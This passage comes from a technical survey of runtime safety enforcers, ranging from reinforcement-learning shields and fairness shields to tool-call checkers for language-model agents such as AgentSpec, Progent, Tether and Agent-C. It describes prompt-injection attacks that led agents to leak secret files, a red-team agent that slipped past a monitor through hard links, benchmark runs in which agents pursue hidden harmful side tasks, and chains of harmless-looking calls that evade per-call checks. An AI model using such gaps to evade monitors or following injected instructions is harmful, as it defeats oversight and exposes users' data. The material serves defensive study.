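An engineer can place the shield before the learning agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. When the shield replaces an unsafe action during learning, the engineer can either punish the agent or give it the reward that the safe action earns.

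If the agent gets the ordinary reward when it chooses an unsafe action, it never learns to avoid that action, because choosing it always turns out well. Alshiekh and colleagues say that even an agent punished for choosing unsafe actions may still learn to choose them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, even if the agent has a perfect record, because the agent may never have learned to act safely without it.

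The tests were simulations. In one, a car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing when the experiment ended. The water-tank controller also reached its best performance sooner with a shield. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting the score. However, punishing an agent for unsafe choices sometimes did harm. In a maze with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best route was one that offered the shield three ranked choices and was not punished for unsafe ones.

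These results are good evidence that a shield need not make an agent worse at its task, but they depend on a good model, and in the mazes the model was exact. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model, and argue that there is no substitute for one when the safety of an action depends on the surroundings.

A wrong model can also cause the shield to stop blocking actions. The game counts as won as soon as the surroundings do something that the model rules out, so if a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would reach a state in which it allows every action. This is reasonable in a proof, which covers only behaviour within the model, but it is a dangerous default for a machine. Anyone who builds a shield should treat an observation that the model rules out as an alarm and hand control to a fallback.

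### Chance and traffic lights

A shield that allows only actions certain to be safe may leave an agent with no allowed actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to cross slippery ground beside lava. Since any step near the lava might end in a slip, the software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in, once, before training starts, and the designer sets a threshold for how much risk the shield accepts. The software can also generate the model automatically, but only because the surroundings are themselves a computer program, which nobody has for real conditions such as the wind around a hospital.

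A threshold that looks strict may permit many violations. If each flight may carry a one in 10,000 risk of entering the hospital's airspace, a company that makes 1,000 flights a day could enter it once every ten days on average.

Traffic rules show how restrictive worst-case assumptions can be. Alshiekh and colleagues list red lights and speed limits among the rules a shield could enforce. Suppose a car with the drone's delay and braking approaches a traffic light at 15 m/s, and the light stays amber for 2.5 seconds. The car needs 45 metres to stop but covers only 37.5 metres during the amber phase. If the light turns amber when the car is 40 metres away, the car can neither stop before the line nor reach it before the light turns red.

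A shield has to keep the car out of this position. If the light could change at any moment, the car must approach it at no more than 12 m/s, because at that speed it needs 30 metres to stop and covers 30 metres during the amber phase. It therefore has to slow down for every green light. If the traffic light broadcast the time of its next change, the shield could let the car keep its speed on most approaches and still obey the law.

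### From physical limits to ethical ones

In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor checks each decision to fire before it reaches the weapon, and allows the robot to fire only if its orders require it and no rule drawn from the laws of war forbids it.

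This method of enforcement is quite ordinary, since it blocks an action unless a rule allows it. The difficulty is establishing the facts that the rules depend on. A governor that forbids firing on civilians must be able to recognise a civilian, and logic cannot correct for a camera that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle. Over-caution does less harm here than it does for a drone in the air, because the robot can usually hold its fire, and doing so is usually safe for everyone except the soldiers it is meant to protect.

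*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to learning agents. Its "normative supervisor" puts a theorem prover inside the agent's control loop. The prover uses defeasible deontic logic, in which an obligation holds unless a stronger rule overrides it, much as an exception overrides the default in a SLEEC rule. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's situation and the norms into logical statements, and the prover works out what the agent must and must not do. The agent can keep its learned behaviour wherever the norms allow it.

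Neufeld and colleagues also wanted to handle apparent contradictions between requirements and situations in which no action complies. A shield like the one that guards the water tank cannot handle those situations, because it exists only if the agent can always comply. But a drone with a failing motor may have to choose between landing in the schoolyard and landing among the herons. A system that can rank violations is more useful there than one designed only to prevent them.

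Two later methods apply the norms during training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor to determine when to punish an agent as it learns, and found that this worked whatever the size of the punishment. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, trained agents to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies include obligations that apply only after a violation, such as the drone's duty to leave the schoolyard at once if it has flown too low over it.

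This kind of training can teach an agent to plan around a norm well in advance, which a supervisor that judges one step at a time cannot do. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the norm, so a designer who needs that guarantee would still have to keep an enforcer running.

### Fairness shields

Some norms apply to a series of decisions rather than any single one. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that is hiring a customer-service team in a bilingual country and wants both languages well represented. A program screens applicants one at a time. For each applicant, a shield receives the person's group and the program's recommendation, then makes the final decision.

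One of the fairness rules they consider compares the acceptance rates of two groups, *a* and *b*:

$$\left|\frac{n_{a1}}{n_a} - \frac{n_{b1}}{n_b}\right| \le \kappa$$

Here *n*ₐ is the number of applicants from group *a*, *n*ₐ₁ is the number accepted, and κ is the largest difference the rule allows. The rule has to hold after a fixed number of decisions.

Changing a recommendation has a cost *c*, and the shield minimises the total cost it expects to pay. It works backwards from the last decision. A complete series has a cost of zero if it is fair and an infinite cost if it is not. Before that, the expected future cost *V* after a history τ is

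$$V(\tau) = \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,\min\{\,V(\tau, \text{keep}),\; c + V(\tau, \text{change})\,\}$$

where θ(*x*) is the probability that the next applicant, recommendation and cost will be *x*. The shield keeps the recommendation or changes it, whichever is cheaper. It never picks an option with an infinite cost. Instead of remembering every applicant, it needs only the four counts in the fairness rule, which makes the calculation manageable.

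Suppose κ is 0.1 and 20 people apply, ten from each group. Before the last decision, the company has accepted six of the ten applicants from group *a* and four of the first nine from group *b*. If it rejects the last applicant, the acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, which breaks the rule. If it accepts, they are 60% and 50%, which the rule allows. The shield therefore accepts the last applicant, even if that person is badly suited to the job.

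Earlier in the series, the shield might have accepted a borderline candidate instead. Cano and colleagues suggest a higher penalty for changing clear-cut decisions, which would favour changing borderline ones. In their experiments, however, every change carried the same penalty, so borderline cases had no such advantage.

Unlike a shield for a tank or a car, this one doesn't need an accurate forecast. If the probabilities θ are wrong, the shield may interfere more than necessary, but the decisions still satisfy the fairness rule. This guarantee depends mainly on recording each applicant's group correctly. It also covers every series of decisions, whereas earlier methods mostly guaranteed fairness on average.

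When one group is small, keeping that promise can force the shield to accept or reject almost everyone in the other group. Suppose the first 19 of the 20 applicants come from group *a*. If the last one comes from group *b*, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points, the shield must already have accepted at most one of the 19, or at least 18. Such a sequence is unlikely if the groups are about equal in size, but it could easily occur at a company with few applicants from a minority.

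Cano and colleagues give three further methods for fairness at regular intervals, such as every quarter. These guarantee fairness only if neither group is too rare in any period. In their experiments on well-known datasets, the fixed-length shields produced a fair result in every run, and the periodic shields did so in most runs. The loss in usefulness was usually small, but it grew as κ became smaller. It was lower if developers had already trained the program to be fair.

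A shield can also break the law while satisfying a statistical rule. It changes some decisions because of the applicant's group, and in some countries it is illegal for an employer to do that on grounds of race or sex. Choosing people for the languages they speak is easier to defend, because the job requires those languages.

### A control loop for SLEEC rules

The rehabilitation robot's rules about encouragement, privacy and pain mostly require it to act, so its enforcer has to start actions as well as stop them. De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time to do this. It places the robot in a control loop whose four stages (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge.

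Suppose a patient stops exercising after six of her ten repetitions. The monitor collects readings from the robot's sensors and turns them into conditions that the rules mention, such as "the patient did too few repetitions". The enforcer passes these conditions to a server, which applies the rules and returns an obligation, here to encourage the patient. An executor translates the obligation into tasks for the robot, such as speaking a sentence. The robot's own task manager then carries out these tasks, which override whatever it had planned.

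The override has to wait until the robot can safely change what it is doing. A robot handing over a hot meal, for example, should probably finish first. The operator can also load a new version of the rules while the robot is working, without changing the rest of its software.

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the robot's possible situations into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered.
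- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule is triggered, but the robot can still put things right by meeting the obligation.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because the rules leave something out, or because it fails to do what they require.

The enforcer is meant to bring the robot back from the critical region to the respectful one. It can only determine which region the robot is in by consulting the rules, and the definition of the respectful region assumes that the rules are complete. When the robot shows the next exercise to the patient with the sore knee, the enforcer records a return to the respectful region. If the rules should have covered her knee but don't, the robot is in the disregarding region, and nothing in the loop can detect the error.

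In their main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and compared the robot's obligations with the expected ones. All 750 matched, but the expected obligations came from the designers' own reading of the rules. The conditions were simulated, so the test didn't cover mistakes a camera might make in counting repetitions.

The test used a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot 4, in place of the humanoid, and the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. The whole loop took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and passing messages and updating the enforcer's records took most of the rest.

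The design is better suited to rules about how to treat people than to rules about collisions. Nobody will notice a delay of 76 milliseconds before a robot says something encouraging, but a drone at 15 m/s would travel more than a metre in that time. A self-driving car with a 100-millisecond cycle would have only 24 milliseconds left for everything else.

In tests on 110 artificial rule sets, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. With around 300 clauses, it was still below 300 milliseconds. The rule sets researchers have published so far are much smaller. The largest has about 40 rules, and a set of that size took 15 milliseconds.

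There is much less evidence from a real humanoid. De Sanctis and colleagues put the system on ARI, a robot made by PAL Robotics, and showed that it followed rule S2, which covers pauses in training. They tested only that rule, and the prototype could not yet handle time limits, although S2's default tells the robot to wait one minute. The demonstration showed that the system can run on a real robot, but it did not measure how often the system would go wrong in a rehabilitation centre.

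### Checking a movement after it has started

The enforcer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* checks a robot's actions before and during their execution. Each skill, such as grasping an object, comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to undo it. The enforcer can allow a request, refuse it, refer it to a person, or change it, for example by slowing an arm near people. A "watcher" then monitors the movement and can pause or reverse it.

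The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm on a mobile base, with 1,000 trials for each method. They compared it with no enforcer, fixed rules, and their own imitation of RoboGuard, a published system that checks a robot's plans before it acts.

| Result | No enforcer | Fixed rules | RoboGuard-style check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 0% | 59.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
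| Violations detected during movement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe movements that continued | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 46.0% | 38.3% | 90.7% |

Checking in advance worked equally well with or without a watcher, but it did not respond to a person who walked up to the arm after it had started to move. This is the study's best argument for continuous checking. The system refused no legitimate requests, though *Harnessing Embodied Agents* attributes this to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation.

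The study includes a proof that no request can reach the robot without going through the checks, and none in its logs did. Yet in one set of 1,000 trials, 17 of 507 unauthorised actions went ahead because the checks wrongly approved them. Even when every request is checked, an unauthorised action can go ahead if a rule misses a case.

The detection rate of 61.3% calls for more caution because it largely reflects the researchers' own assumption. Their simulated watcher had no real sensor data to interpret. It detected each violation with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, and these values average 0.6. When the researchers varied the probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6% to zero. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens after a violation is detected, but not about how well a real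 robot would detect one.

The watcher was worst at detecting people who came too close, catching only 24.8% of those cases, compared with 73.5% of cases in which the robot moved too fast. It was designed to react to people only in the environment labelled as shared with humans, to reduce false alarms elsewhere. But a visitor who wanders into a test area is as easy to injure as one in a hospital corridor. A real robot should watch for people everywhere, because a false alarm only makes it pause, while a person it misses may be injured.

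Reversing a movement worked in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions have nothing to reverse. If the enforcer itself crashes, the system stops everything. This is the cautious choice, but *Harnessing Embodied Agents* acknowledges that it could cause failures when time is short. An arm holding a box can usually freeze without harm, but a drone would fall if stopping everything also stopped its rotors, so it needs a backup controller that keeps working if the enforcer crashes.

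## How is a language-model agent's next action checked before it takes effect?

A language-model agent is easier to stop than a drone, because the model can only write text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or ends the task.

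A tool call has no external effect until software runs the requested function, so an enforcer can check the call first. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes tool calls as a natural enforcement point because all of an agent's external effects pass through them. A tool call also has a fixed structure, unlike the model's reasoning, so a program can compare a recipient's address with a list without interpreting that reasoning.

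### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Never send confidential data outside the company." The model reads this sentence along with the user's request and the emails, web pages and documents that its tools return. The instruction makes a violation less likely, but other text can make it more likely again. In indirect prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read.

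*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a small test of such an attack. An agent built on the model GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address for a supposedly mandatory compliance audit. Although the agent's prompt included a warning against leaking data, it sent out secret merger plans in all five trials. When FORGE checked each action, the agent leaked nothing in any trial.

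GPT-4.1-mini is a small and fairly old model, and stronger models probably resist prompt injection better. On AgentDojo, a much larger test of prompt injection, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against agents whose prompts repeated the user's request. Adding FORGE cut this to 0.9%, but the agents completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%.

Even a low failure rate adds up over thousands of actions, and an attacker can keep rewording the hidden text until some version works.

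### A rule with a trigger, a condition and a response

AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed, puts the check outside the model. Each rule names a trigger (the event that activates it), a condition to check and a response. This rule covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob and a new colleague called Bob, and the model picks the colleague.

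1. The model proposes a transfer of $100 to the colleague's account.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the proposal before the banking tool runs. The proposal is a transfer, so it triggers the rule.
3. AgentSpec runs `is_to_family_member`, a short function that somebody has written in Python. The function returns "false", so the condition "not a family member" is true.
4. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. If the user agrees, the transfer goes ahead; otherwise the agent stops.

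If the model had picked the son, the money would have gone through without a question. But the rule depends on the function being correct. If the function compares first names instead of account numbers, it counts the colleague as family.

A response can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider its plan. This last option leaves the decision with the model, so it does not guarantee that the agent will follow the policy.

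Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, a household robot and the Apollo self-driving system.

| Domain | Test cases | Result with rules | Average time to check conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | 2.83 ms |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | The robot completed no hazardous task | 1.11 ms |
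| Driving | 8 scenarios that had led to violations or a stuck car | The car complied in every run | Not reported |

AgentSpec caught 333 of 422 risky programs, or 79%, although Wang and colleagues report over 90%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code lacked the flaw that the instructions asked for. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through a program's running time. The rules flagged only three of the 25 programs in that category.

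The researchers also inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. All 750 instructions were risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, breaking and dropping things. The rules reduced this to zero in every category, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, prevented 96 hazards. For example, if the robot has filled a mug and found a laptop, the rule stops it just before it pours the liquid onto the laptop.

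These results are good for hazards that somebody foresaw, but they provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has described. Wang and colleagues developed their rules from descriptions of the risks and a tenth of the cases, and they took the driving rules from the same project as the eight scenarios. Rules that a language model wrote did less well.

Unless a rule has to wait for a person, the check delays an action by only a few milliseconds, which is negligible beside the 25 seconds of an average coding run or the 10 seconds of a household task.

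### A second model as judge

AgentSpec needs conditions that a program can test. A rule against sharing a customer's details with "people who have no need to know them" is hard to write in that form, but a language model can make a reasonable guess about who needs to know. Some developers therefore use a second model to judge the agent's actions.

*GuardAgent* (2024) describes a judge that takes safety requirements in ordinary language, plans how to check them, then writes and runs the checking code. Its reported accuracy was above 98% on a test of access to healthcare data and above 83% on a test of web agents. The judge did not affect how well the agents did their tasks.

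*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks an agent's proposed actions against rules that a language model has extracted from policy documents and translated into temporal logic. For each proposed action, it retrieves the rules for that kind of action, uses models and search tools to establish the relevant facts, and runs code to check each rule.

ShieldAgent doesn't simply block every action that breaks a rule. Each rule *r* has a weight θ, usually learned from examples. ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does not, and gives each a probability:

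$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{r \text{ kept}} \theta_r\Big)$$

The sum covers the rules that hold in that world, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{do not act}) \ge \epsilon$$

where the operator chooses the threshold ε. Suppose that deleting a customer's record would break one rule with a weight of 2, and leaving the record alone would break none. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If the rule's weight were only 0.5, the difference would be −0.24. With ε set to −0.3, ShieldAgent would block the deletion in the first case but allow it in the second, even though it breaks a rule in both.

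Chen and colleagues chose adjustable weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. Weighting is sensible for rules of doubtful quality, but it gives up the guarantee that an AgentSpec rule provides.

They compared several judges on recorded runs of web agents. The ranges below cover two kinds of attack.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Seconds per run |
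|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 |

Chen and colleagues built both ShieldAgent and the benchmark, so an independent test might show a smaller lead. GPT-4o on its own identified less than a third of the rules that agents had broken, which suggests that giving a model a long policy and asking whether an agent has broken it is a poor way to enforce the policy.

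The judges helped less when they gave feedback to a working agent. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, 22.8% of the tasks the agent completed complied with the policy without a judge, compared with 36.1% with GuardAgent and 50.7% with ShieldAgent. ShieldAgent's best result in any of the six environments was 80.5%, so at least 19.5% of completed tasks in each one still broke the policy. These figures exclude tasks the agent failed to complete, so they don't show whether the feedback made it fail more often.

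### Limits on what each tool may do

Progent relies on least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Its rules allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. Few people would write new rules for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more.

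In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy must expand to allow reading emails and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary.

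The weak point is the model that revises the policy, because it reads the attacker's email too. Progent therefore checks each revision with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent automatically applies a revision that only removes permissions, but requires approval for one that adds any. A hidden instruction may mislead the model, but it cannot add permissions without that approval.

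With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. However, these tests approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. This made the tests demanding, but it also meant that the solver's guarantee played no part in the result. The attack rates were low because a language model drafted mostly sensible policies. Even without revisions, the initial policy cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

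*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result could cause Progent to relax its limits. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves new permissions refuses the bad ones. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person each time approval is needed seems practical.

Least privilege also can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission. If an agent may buy any suitable laptop, a seller can trick it into choosing an overpriced one, and the purchase would still be allowed. Progent doesn't check the text the agent writes to its user either. A judge could at least try to detect both problems.

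### When a command hides its effects

Rules about arguments work well for a tool such as `send_email`, whose arguments include the recipient. A coding agent's main tool is often a shell, which takes a single argument, the command to run. The command `python tidy.py` might sort some files or delete them all, and its text doesn't show which. One of AgentSpec's checks looks for destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but a script can delete the same files in other ways.

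Even a command that looks perfectly clear can change its meaning. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with three steps:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
2. It copies a confidential list of the company's servers over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

The two upload commands are identical, but the one in step 3 leaks the list. An enforcer that checks only the text of each command has to allow both or block both. Running the command to find out what it does would reveal the leak only after it had happened.

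### Tether: run the command first, then decide whether to keep the result

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and then decides whether to keep the effects.

1. Tether starts the command in a temporary layer on top of the real files. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes stays in the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or use the network. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
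3. Tether translates these records into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including read, copy, delete, upload and gain administrator rights.
4. A monitor checks the abstract actions against the policy.
5. If the policy allows all of them, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. If not, it throws the layer away.

The monitor gives every file a label, which in the main policy runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. It also keeps a label 𝒯 for everything the agent has read so far. Writing σ for a file's label and ⊔ for the higher of two labels, reading a file *r* and copying a file *s* to a destination *d* have these effects:

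$$\text{read}(r):\ \mathcal{T}' = \mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r) \qquad\qquad \text{copy}(s,d):\ \sigma'(d) = \sigma(s) \sqcup \text{loc}(d)$$

Here loc(*d*) is the label of the destination's folder. In the example, the report starts as Public, so the monitor allows the first upload. The copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so the monitor blocks the second upload. The monitor would still block it if the list first passed through several temporary files, because the label moves with each copy.

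System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with the contents. So if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms, but it avoids missing a leak.

The monitor and its policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The policy that runs is the same one that the proofs are about. Sistla and colleagues proved some general facts, for example that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a denial. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy that they used in their tests. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context, provided that the agent starts without any. Such a proof has the form

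$$\forall\, \bar{a}:\ \neg\,\text{bad}\big(\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar{a})\big)$$

which means that no sequence of actions *ā*, however long, can lead from the starting state S₀ to a bad state under the policy Π. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs. This is less risky than it sounds, because Lean checks every step.

### How well Tether worked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

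| Monitor | Attacks caught, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks caught, LinuxArena | False alarms, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether caught every attack, while Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts and could give different verdicts on the same run. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy missed only two attacks and raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether. Some operators might reasonably prefer that combination where a missed attack would do little damage.

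The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues left out attacks that used databases or background processes, and attacks that could be detected only by judging content. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came when the agent edited protected system files without being asked to, and a careful operator might want to know about those edits. Another 17 came after the agent read sensitive files, often through commands that searched the whole disk. Tether treated the agent as having learned the secrets in those files and blocked what the agent did next.

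When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Tether's overall false-alarm rate is 4.7%. If an agent did 10,000 tasks and ten involved an attack, Tether would block about 470 harmless tasks along with the ten attacks, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes. A person reviewing every block could easily start approving everything.

### What the proof leaves out

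The proof covers sequences of abstract actions, but not whether Tether translates real commands into the right ones. If the tracer misses a way of copying a file, the copy lacks the label and the monitor approves the leak. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating random chains of file operations and by telling another agent to get past the monitor. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file two names. The attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only ten tasks.

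The guarantee also relies on the operating system, the tracer, the temporary file layer and the proxy, none of which the proof covers. A command may need the reply to a request sent through the proxy before it can continue, so Tether has to decide on each request while the command is still running. Ligatti and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with emails. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard its changes to files but can't recall requests already sent.

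The tracer cannot follow some kinds of activity. Sistla and colleagues therefore block certain fast methods of moving data, and a stricter version of their policy also blocks background processes and databases. This prevents activity from bypassing the tracer, but it also rules out a lot of ordinary software work. Preventing such bypasses is still essential, because no rule can stop an action that never passes the enforcement point. In 2026, for example, misconfigured tests let agents reach real outside systems.

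An agent can do harm without breaking any rule about files or networks. If its task is to edit a payment program, it can add a line that sends a small share of each payment to the wrong account. Tether would record this as a permitted change to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require judging the content of a change, and they suggest adding a language model to classify such changes. The combined system would probably catch more harm, but its guarantee for those changes would depend on the language model classifying them correctly.

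## How does an enforcer catch a violation that no single action commits?

Suppose an insurance company uses an agent to handle car claims. The agent reads the record of a customer named Anna, summarizes it, and emails the summary to an outside repair garage. The company allows each of these actions because each is part of claims work. But a privacy rule says that a customer's personal data may leave the company only with that customer's consent. Anna has not consented, so the three actions together break the rule.

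An enforcer that checks only the third step has an address and some text, and neither shows that the text came from Anna's record. To stop the email, the enforcer has to store some information about the first two steps, and which actions it blocks depends on what it stores.

| What the enforcer remembers | What happens to emails to the garage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It allows them all, including Anna's summary |
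| Whether the agent has read any customer record | It blocks them all from then on, even a question about opening hours |
| Which texts came from a customer record | It blocks the summary and allows the question |
| Which customer each text came from, and who has consented | It blocks Anna's summary and allows one about Ben, who has consented |

The second row works like Schneider's two-state enforcer, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. This upholds the privacy rule but makes the agent nearly useless. The last row is what the company wants, and it requires the most bookkeeping.

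*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests that the enforcer keep a few values for each task and update them after each step, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole trace every time. Examples are the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether a person has given approval.

Attackers already exploit enforcers that check one tool call at a time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) cites research in which chains of harmless-looking calls succeeded against leading models more than 90% of the time.

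### Agent-C: rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduce Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order in which an agent calls its tools. Slightly simplified, the insurer's rule would look like this:

```
Before( email_garage(customer = c), True,
        check_consent(customer = d),
        c == d && output == "yes" )
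```

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, where *t* and *t′* are positions in the trace:

$$\forall t:\ \text{email}_t(c) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{check}_{t'}(d) \,\wedge\, c = d \,\wedge\, \text{output}_{t'} = \text{yes}$$

Before the agent emails a garage about a customer, it must check that customer's consent and receive the answer "yes". Ben's consent does not permit an email about Anna. A rule can also use a tool's own data, for example to check that a refund goes back to the card used to pay for the order.

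When the model proposes a call *a*, Agent-C adds it to the trace τ and asks a solver whether the extended trace and the rules Ψ can both be true:

$$[\![\tau \cdot a]\!] \,\wedge\, [\![\Psi]\!]$$

Agent-C accepts a call if at least one continuation would comply with the rules, and otherwise rejects it. This is the same test that defines a violation of a safety property.

Rules of the form "after opening a file, close it" are liveness properties, so the solver never rejects a call for leaving a file open. Agent-C checks such rules when the model tries to finish, and ends the session with an error if the file is still open. Kamath and colleagues' compliance theorem for whole sessions covers only those that end without this error, so Agent-C can detect that a required action is missing but can't make the agent take it.

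When Agent-C rejects a call, its next step depends on whether it can access the model's probabilities for each next word. If it can, it deletes the call from the tool's name onward and makes the model rewrite that part, with the rejected version now less likely. Companies that offer their models only through a server don't expose these probabilities, so for those models Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 42.1% of retail tasks when it rewrote part of a rejected call and 36.5% when it started again from scratch.

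Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and wrote 17 hostile cases for each setting. They also tested AgentSpec, which applies trigger-and-condition rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent is following a written policy. These are the results on the ordinary retail tasks.

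| Model and enforcer | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

In the hostile retail cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time on its own and never with Agent-C.

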